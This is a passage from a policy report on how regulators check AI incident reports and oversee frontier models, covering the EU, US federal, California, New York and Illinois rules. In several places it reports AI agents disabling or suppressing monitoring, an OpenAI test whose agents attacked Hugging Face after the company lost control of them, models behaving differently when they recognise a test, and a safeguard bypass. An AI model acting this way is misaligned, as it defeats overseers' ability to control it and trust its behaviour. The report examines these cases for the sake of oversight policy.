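In July, the Congressional Research Service identified gaps in the review process. A developer might stay out of it, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and a review might be too short to find the risks. The Fable 5 case illustrates the last problem. Despite thousands of hours of testing, an outside team found a new way past the model's safeguards within days of the launch. Thirty days would be enough to run a fixed set of tests, but not to show that nobody will ever find a bypass.

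Participating agencies will hold sensitive details about unreleased models and how they could be used in attacks, which the Congressional Research Service warns could make the government a target for malicious actors. Developers that take part may also face more questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming. These questions overlap with those BIS would have asked under its 2024 proposal, but developers can now decline to answer.

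The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark. Tests of hacking ability must be replaced regularly as models improve, so an underfunded benchmark could soon give almost every new model a top score and no longer help agencies choose which ones to review.

Review before release matters more for models with openly published weights, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas it can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who have little reason to submit them to the NSA. Officials discussed open models with companies at the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under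 wraps* (2026), but the outcome is not public.

### The dispute over secrecy

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to keep the framework private. Only the decision in the order to classify the benchmark is public, and there are good reasons for it. Developers could game a published test, and a foreign attacker could learn from it which techniques American agencies consider dangerous and which ones they don't test for. Companies also need some confidence that officials will not reveal their trade secrets.

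These reasons apply much less to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a review can last 30 days or that a developer has two weeks to appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She cites export controls as a precedent, because the government published the encryption key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

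A threshold for hacking ability is harder to publish than an encryption key length, which is a number any engineer can look up. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, while the government keeps the detailed tests classified. For example, the government could announce that it will review any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers would then know what to look for, though they would still have to judge whether their model came close.

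Anthropic's proposal for judging jailbreaks shows that a standard can be public without revealing much sensitive information. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Commerce might have disagreed, but a shared scale would have clarified the disagreement.

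De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. To hold it longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons, which would prevent a request from turning into an indefinite delay. Testers might find something alarming on the last day, but officials could still use any emergency powers the law gives them.

Under her proposal, a developer that objected to a decision would get a written explanation and could appeal to another government authority. The order offers neither, and it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A company could still challenge a separate legal action such as the export-control letter, but there is no stated way to appeal a designation by the NSA. Anthropic's experience in June supports her call for written explanations, since the company had to work out for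 itself which report had led to the order.

Critics on both the left and the right object to the secrecy. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use the process to favor friends and punish enemies, and it notes that the Pentagon has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not know the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies are taking part. None of this proves that the administration has abused the process, but outsiders cannot tell a fair decision from a biased one if the selection rules are secret.

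Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage, because they can use a new model while their competitors wait. De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in early August, with no published criteria for joining them. Smaller AI developers similarly complain that the private rulebook may give their larger competitors a head start, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

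The agencies could answer part of this criticism by publishing annual figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. De Mooy proposes this, along with prompt notice of any restriction. The figures would show whether reviews stayed within 30 days, while revealing almost nothing about the tests.

Both companies in the June cases have asked for firmer rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts." OpenAI has called for mandatory CAISI testing before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which notes that such a rule would also favor large, well-funded companies. A law could set the deadlines and right of appeal that the order lacks, but Congress had not passed one by late November 2026.

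## How regulators check reports and decide what needs closer oversight

Officials who receive a report have to work out whether it is accurate and whether it calls for action. They can compare it with other evidence, question the company and test the model themselves. They then either impose a measure or take no further action. The European Commission has legal powers for each of these steps. In California, the office that receives the reports can do little more than read them and pass them on, so in 2026 the state relied on its attorney general instead.

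### From a report to a decision

Curlew, the invented company from the earlier sections, has until October 30, 2027 to send New York a summary saying that its model can sometimes disable the software that monitors it. An official would probably start by comparing the summary with what Curlew has already published. The finding might exceed a danger threshold in Curlew's framework, and the company's transparency report, ten days old by then, might describe the same result in milder terms. Summaries from other developers could show whether their models can also disable monitoring software.

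If doubts remained, the official could ask how often the model disabled the monitor, what task it was doing at the time, and whether Curlew fixed the problem before releasing the model. A test could then show whether the fix works. Each step takes more time and skill than the one before, so officials can't take every report through all of them. Most reports should lead to no action, because the company will already have dealt with the problem.

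The 2023 US order set out only parts of this process. Commerce would receive the reports, and BIS's proposed rule added rounds of written questions. The order also required the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but it did not connect those tests to the reports. It left open who would compare one company's answers with another's, which answers would justify a government test, and what officials could do about a model that turned out to be dangerous. Commerce would have needed a different law to restrict such a model, which is why it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

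| Step | 2023 US order (revoked) | EU | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Commerce Department | AI Office | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Compare with other evidence | Not stated | Expert panel can send alerts | Reports from the public and from employees | University center will help review frameworks |
| Ask questions | Only in the BIS proposal | Binding requests | Attorney general can issue subpoenas | DIGIT might add questions by regulation |
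| Test the model | Tools planned, with no link to reports | Commission can require access | No power in SB 53 | University center will evaluate AI systems |
| Impose a measure | Not stated | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue |

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It made its first binding requests for information that month.

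Officials first have to know which models carry the systemic-risk duties, and they mostly learn this from providers' notices. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a qualifying model that its provider failed to report. It must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so competitors and researchers may notice if a model is missing.

The scientific panel is a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. If an expert found that a small model was unusually good at designing pathogens, the panel could bring it to the Commission's attention without any report from the developer. The Commission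 does not have to act on an alert.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to allege a violation. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may settle the question without a formal demand. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

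If the documents don't answer the question, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also require access to the model through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or by other technical means, including source code.

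What testers can learn depends on the type of access they have. Through an API, they get roughly what a customer gets, including the safeguards. They could find out whether Curlew's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not how much help it would give if a thief removed the safeguards. They also couldn't check whether the model still disables Curlew's monitoring software, because that software runs on Curlew's own computers. For that, they would need a copy of Curlew's internal setup or permission to work inside it.

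Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with the Act's duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." The text doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a restriction or recall, which is the more drastic step. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

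These powers mainly concern models on the European market. A recall would stop Curlew from selling its model in Europe, but Curlew's engineers in San Francisco could keep using it. If the model's main risk comes from what it does inside the company, most of the risk would remain.

### What California can do with a report

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send. Cal OES may also review incident reports from the public, but doesn't have to. Cal OES and the attorney general can share incident reports and risk summaries with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), the versions that legislators and the governor see may be redacted.

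The law does not give Cal OES the power to demand more information, inspect a company or test a model. If Curlew's summary were one vague sentence, the office could ask for details, but Curlew could decline. The Department of Technology can use what it learns to recommend changes to how the law defines frontier models and their developers, but it doesn't judge individual models.

The attorney general is therefore the only official who can force a company to answer, and he normally acts when he suspects a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

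Staff at an emergency office know how to decide quickly which hospital or power company to warn, as they would need to if a developer reported an attack in progress. But judging whether a company has tested a model properly for deception is a very different job.

### SB 53's first year

Little public evidence exists so far about how well California's reports work. In February 2026, Cal OES had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The office will begin issuing yearly anonymized summaries of incidents in 2027, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026 or how many reports were late.

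Two think tanks assessed SB 53 in the autumn. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues, in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, call the law a critical first step but list remaining work, including ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but the law regulates both Anthropic and OpenAI.

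These assessments mainly support the law's design. Outsiders have had to judge compliance from individual disputes. The first was the Midas Project's allegation in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The public therefore can't tell whether officials examined the claim and found no violation or never looked into it.

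A much more serious case began in July, when about 700 agents from an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16.

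According to the California attorney general's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state also accused the company of stonewalling the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

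If the figures are right, the state learned the full number through an investigation that followed a public attack. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these incidents, because under that law a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The company may have reported some of them anyway, but any reports to Cal OES would be confidential.

One disclosure comes closer to meeting the statutory definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its agents' behavior did not show such an increase.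 The public doesn't know whether it made this argument to Cal OES, filed a report or did neither.

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both apply to all businesses. News accounts of the complaint don't mention a claim under SB 53, which suggests the older laws fit the alleged conduct better.

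California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's attacks with an executive order in September, and the expert panel he convened issued its recommendations on November 18. The panel wants companies to report more kinds of incidents and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, which would give officials a way to act on an urgent report besides filing a lawsuit.

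Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the recommendations had become law by early December and that the legislature was due to return on December 7. There is no public sign that a confidential report to Cal OES has changed any official decision, though one could have done so without outsiders knowing.

### New York's office and evaluation center

New York launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university, when it opened its registration portal in November. The center will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and will evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers.

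This should help with a weakness of the state laws, which let companies choose their own danger thresholds. A reviewer who reads every framework can see when one company's threshold for cyberattacks is much higher than everyone else's and ask why. DIGIT could then use its rulemaking power to set firmer requirements.

It isn't clear whether companies will have to give the center unreleased models or unredacted documents. Even if they don't, its staff could test released models. The federal testing center CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The DeepSeek models were below the compute threshold in SB 53, so regulators can also use this kind of testing to check models that no state report covers. But they can't use it to find out what a model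 did when a company used it internally.

### Auditors as a check on companies

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, supporters sought a similar requirement in California and New York, but neither law included it. From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full audit report, and the public will get a redacted summary.

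The auditor checks a company against its own promises. If Curlew promised in its framework only to "consider" delaying a release after a bad test result, it would pass the audit as long as it had considered a delay. The audit would be much more useful if the framework specified which result would stop a release.

Lawyers disagree about when some other duties in Illinois begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the duty to report incidents within 72 hours as also starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster lists a delay only for the frameworks and audits. If the later date is right, the state will collect disclosure statements in 2027 without requiring any incident reports that year.

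California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited. The other law, SB 813, lets the state credential "independent verification organizations," which can apply voluntarily. Newsom's September order moved some of the deadlines in these laws forward by about a year.

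Even under such rules, an auditor has a financial reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies in order to be hired again. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis because banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities that the banks were selling. The governor's panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke the license of an auditor that isn't independent or competent enough. If officials assigned the auditors, companies could still pay for the work, but an auditor would no longer risk losing its next contract by writing a critical report.

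The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site. An independent committee that will oversee the teams and assess compliance is supposed to meet by January 31, 2027.

An auditor inside a company can look at logs and unreleased models that officials never see, so the accord could uncover problems. But the findings may stay inside the companies. If the committee found that a company had hidden a serious incident, officials might not learn about it unless someone chose to tell them.

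### Whistleblowers

Employees can notice a false report before outsiders can. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act, such as a missing incident report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

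If a company punishes a protected employee for such a warning, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows a violation occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. This makes it riskier for a company to fire someone soon after a warning and blame poor performance.

The protection may not cover an engineer in another department who finds evidence that model weights were stolen, because it is limited to employees responsible for managing such risks. The governor's panel wants to extend it to contractors and former employees, who may know just as much. In his complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and legal protection does little for staff who are afraid to use it. According to Tam, Connecticut's law is narrower than those of the other states and focuses on whistleblower protections and internal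 channels for reporting risks.

A whistleblower can tell officials where to look but may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Someone on a safety team might see an alarming test result and not know that another team fixed the problem the following week. Officials who can request documents or test the model can check the claim. In California, that official is again the attorney general.

### Records from computing providers

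Officials can also check a developer's claims about training against the records of the company that rented it the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records of large customers' use and help verify what those customers do. A provider can count how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data.

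For example, a developer might claim that it trained its largest model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold in the state laws. Its cloud provider's records show that it used 100 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips could have performed up to 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At a typical utilization of 40%, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. The developer's figure would account for all the chip-hours only if the chips ran at about 22% of peak.

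Officials could ask the developer to explain the difference, and the developer's own logs should contain the answer. The difference wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because it might have run the chips inefficiently or used nearly half of them for failed experiments and for serving customers.

None of the three state laws requires cloud providers to report such data. The proposed federal rules on foreign customers would have required some of it, but for a different purpose. Large developers that own their data centers have no outside provider whose records officials could use, so an auditor would need to inspect the developers' logs. The California panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would be hard to verify without provider records or developer logs.

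### Getting reports to people who can use them

Even a truthful report does little good if it stays with an office that can't act on it. Two research proposals from 2024 address this problem.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues that developers should report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to government. With this information, officials could design better-targeted rules, and other developers could learn about a risk before their own models cause harm. Co-author Gillian Hadfield later served on Newsom's panel.

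In Curlew's case, the government could receive the full test results, including the method the model used to disable the monitor. Other developers might receive a description of the weakness in the monitoring software, without Curlew's name or any trade secrets. They could then check their own systems, which they can't do if Curlew's finding exists only in a confidential summary. But companies may hesitate to share such findings because competitors could use them in marketing and injured customers could use them in court.

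*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposes a procedure for a narrower set of reports. The procedure is modeled on one in cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and give it time to release a fix. Anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and forward the important ones to "defenders," meaning agencies and companies that can study and respond to the danger.

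This would have helped with Tern, the invented developer whose red team discovered in September that its new model was unusually good at hacking. A coordinator could have passed the news to CISA and the makers of the affected software within days, leaving them about two months before the model's release to fix the flaws the model had found.

A coordinator might also have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department cut off foreign users before anyone had publicly established how much the Amazon researchers' technique added to what attackers could already do. A coordinator could have tried the same tasks on other models first and given both sides the results.

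This approach works less well for dangers that have no quick defense. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days, but if a model can help someone make a pathogen, a vaccine might take a year or more, and spreading the news could help people who want to cause harm. The coordinator's collection of dangerous findings would also be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. For biological risks, the coordinator would probably have to tell far fewer people and concentrate on getting the developer to change the model.

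No state has created such a coordinator. Cal OES is allowed to forward a report to another agency but has no duty to find the people who could fix the problem.

### Staff, expertise and the limits of tests

The offices that check these reports are small compared with the companies that write them. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had just over 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people working on subjects other than dangerous models. A small team can read a few dozen reports carefully, but evaluating even one leading model takes specialists in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning, and AI companies compete for the same people.

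Tests of AI models also prove less than they may seem to. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and every one fails, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If users made a million similar attempts, up to 10,000 might therefore succeed. This limit holds only if real attackers are no better than the testers, which is doubtful when attackers have months to work and can share their methods.

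Models sometimes behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its output sometimes stated that the situation looked like a test. If a model is more careful in such situations, a good test result may not hold in ordinary use. Bonta's complaint cites an OpenAI research report that found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so this problem may grow. Testers can make a scenario more realistic by using real tasks and tools, but such a test can itself cause an incident if it is connected to the internet.

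Regulators should ask how hard the testers tried, what access they had and whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test. They also need to know which version of the model was tested. A company may update its model every few weeks, while an evaluation that begins with a formal request for access could take months. Customers may be using a different version by the time officials have a result.

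## Legal authority, confidentiality and penalties

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that a US executive order binds private parties only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to impose its duties on developers. US state legislatures and the EU's lawmakers passed their own statutes, so they don't need such a delegation, though the states must still respect the First Amendment.

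### The survey power and its limits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, mainly to let the government put military orders first and expand production. Section 705 also lets the president require reports, inspect records and enter premises when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. He can also gather information for studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense." BIS relied on this section when it surveyed AI developers in January 2024.

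Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case that Biden went too far, in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She concedes that the Act's wording is broad but reads it as limited by the Act's purpose, which is to ensure that the country has the goods it needs for its defense. Earlier presidents used the Act for weapons, energy and pandemic supplies, usually because physical goods were scarce. AI was not scarce, and Mehra argues that the reports would have been more useful for writing future regulations than for producing anything.

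She expects a court to look for a clear connection, or "nexus," between the order and the statute's purpose. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance.

The government can justify surveying an industry even when there is no shortage, since one reason for a survey is to find out whether a shortage is coming. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has surveyed many other industries for decades. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense also covers the protection of critical infrastructure, which Congress added after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That gives BIS a reasonable basis for asking developers whether their models can break into a power company's network.

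Mehra's evidence that the order had vague social aims comes mostly from the order's general passages on fraud, discrimination and jobs. The reporting section covered training, weights and red-teaming, and its stated purpose was to ensure reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure." It would also be hard to show that the reports had great economic significance, since BIS estimated that they would take each company 333 hours a year.

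The objection is stronger against BIS's proposed rule than against the single survey. Quarterly reports with no end date, plus open-ended questions about safety, look more like supervision than a study. But Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. An order written that way could have required much of the same information, so the dispute is partly about how a president justifies the questions. No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked Biden's order.

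Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it had done 53 times by 2023, according to Morrison Foerster. The 2018 renewal kept section 705 in force only until September 30, 2025, so BIS can lawfully send a compulsory AI survey in December 2026 only if a later extension is in force. Even then, the Act is a poor basis for a permanent reporting system, because the duty to report would lapse whenever Congress failed to renew the Act on time.

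### The legal force of the October demand

The SI Force, a White House task force, can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement, although Curi and colleagues called its October 9 statement a "mandate" in their headline. The task force cited no statute. A company would not have broken any law just by ignoring the statement, but failing to report an incident could violate SB 53 if the incident met California's definition.

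Some members of the task force do have legal powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a member, according to Shorouk News. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets his agency order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It could use the same power to ask a handful of developers about past incidents. A standing duty for every developer to report future incidents immediately would be much harder to base on this power and would probably need a rule or a new law.

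The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. It will coordinate the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI and act as its main contact with the SI Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Stephen Weiss, a senior department official, said it plans to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. But prosecutors can't charge a company for failing to report a risk unless a law required it to.

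Prosecutors can charge a company for knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency, even if the statement was voluntary. A company that answers the October demand therefore takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by staying silent. The risk is small for an honest company, but its lawyers may still advise it to say less or to wait until it is sure of the facts.

The administration's main alternative to regulation is the threat of lawsuits over the incidents themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent breaks into a server without anyone asking it to. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at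 the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law." *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that existing laws may not give a clear answer.

The demand therefore depends more on political pressure than on law. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to take two Anthropic models off the market, although Congress had not written those controls with chatbots in mind. A developer might report an incident simply to stay on good terms with officials who have that power.

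### Keeping reports confidential

Companies that report to a federal agency worry first about disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), though the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A model's architecture or a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards should easily qualify, but a plain statement that an incident happened might not, especially if the developer has already told the victims.

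The Defense Production Act has its own protection for survey answers, under which an official who willfully discloses them without authorization can face a fine or up to a year in prison. Reports that companies send voluntarily under the October 2026 guidance don't automatically get that protection, so the agency would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions to withhold them and defend that decision in court if a requester sued.

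California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law. Cal OES must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to other parts of government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. California's exemption doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy, because federal law determines who can see that copy.

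Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data strictly necessary for their work and must delete it once they no longer need it.

These rules do not prevent hacking. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline after an intruder got into them, and the CIA and FBI have also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. In an earlier case that is even closer to AI reporting, hackers got into a CISA system in January 2024 that held security plans and vulnerability assessments chemical plants had been legally required to file. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but warned that they might have had access to them.

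A collection of AI reports could be more useful to a thief than any one company's files, because it would show the weaknesses of every major developer in one place. Agencies can reduce this danger by collecting less. For example, Curlew, the invented developer from earlier sections, could tell New York officials that its model can disable the monitoring software and how often it does so, and let them read the exact method at its office. The officials could not reexamine the method later without Curlew's help, but the state's file would be much less useful to a thief.

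### Compelled reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it also protects companies to some extent. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally let states require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services in advertising. Courts look more closely at laws that require businesses to state an opinion or take a side on a disputed subject.

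Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are the most serious warning for SB 53. The court found that requirements in two laws probably violated the First Amendment. One law required online businesses to assess and document the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and to give the state those assessments on request. The other required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

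A developer could argue that SB 53's risk summaries do the same thing, because "catastrophic risk" is disputed and an assessment of it is an opinion. But the earlier laws pressed companies to judge what their users could say or see. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, so the state doesn't dictate the conclusion. These differences should help California, though a court could still treat rules about what a chatbot may explain as rules about speech.

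The free-speech argument is weaker against confidential reports, which don't force a company to repeat the government's message to its customers. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's free-speech objection to filing its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the agency would be the only reader.

How easily a reporting duty can be defended in court also depends on what the report must contain. "On July 20 the model switched off its monitor" is a statement of fact, while "The remaining risk of mass casualties is acceptable" is a judgment that experts might dispute. Incident reports should be the easiest to defend because they consist mostly of facts and go to a government office. Public transparency reports are the most exposed to a challenge because large developers must include summaries of their own risk assessments.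 If a court struck down only the public reporting requirement, officials would still receive the confidential reports, but outsiders would lose their main way of comparing a company's conduct with its promises.

### Penalties for silence and false reports

The largest penalties are in Europe. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, ignores a binding request for information, refuses access for an evaluation, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

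California limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and only its attorney general can seek them. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden false statement about risk, or violating its own framework. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its legislature originally voted for limits of $10 million and $30 million. Like California, Illinois leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

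Curlew has $2 billion in annual revenue, so its largest possible fine in Europe is $60 million. A single violation in California could cost it at most $1 million, or 0.05% of a year's revenue. The gap is wider for companies with more revenue because the European limit, unlike the American ones, rises with revenue.

Another gap in SB 53 is that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section covers only large ones. If a well-funded startup with little revenue hid an incident that had injured someone, the attorney general could not seek the $1 million penalty. He could try California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, but its civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. Legislators could fix this by removing the word "large" from the penalty section.

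The maximum total penalty under a "per violation" limit also depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that fails to report five separate incidents has presumably committed five violations, but it is less clear how many it commits if it fails to report that one agent broke into five companies in a night. The method of counting could matter a great deal if states broaden their definitions of an incident. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that disclosures by AI companies since July involve tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those would not qualify as critical safety incidents under the current laws.

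A fine of $1 million is unlikely to persuade a company to report an incident it has decided to hide. If its managers think there is a one-in-ten chance that the state will find out, the expected fine is at most $100,000, while news of the incident could cost the company a contract worth many times that. The fine matters more for companies that are careless, since it gives their lawyers a reason to insist on a proper reporting procedure. Managers tempted to hide an incident probably have more reason to fear a whistleblower, a lawsuit by the victims, or a broad investigation like the one that led California to sue OpenAI.

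No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. The Commission could not fine these providers until August, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's law had been in force since January, but the state's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

### Who would get the liability relief

On November 12, SI Force officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. Reports differ on which companies they meant. According to Shorouk News, Bloomberg reported that the relief is meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Bloomberg presents it as a shift from threats in October to incentives.

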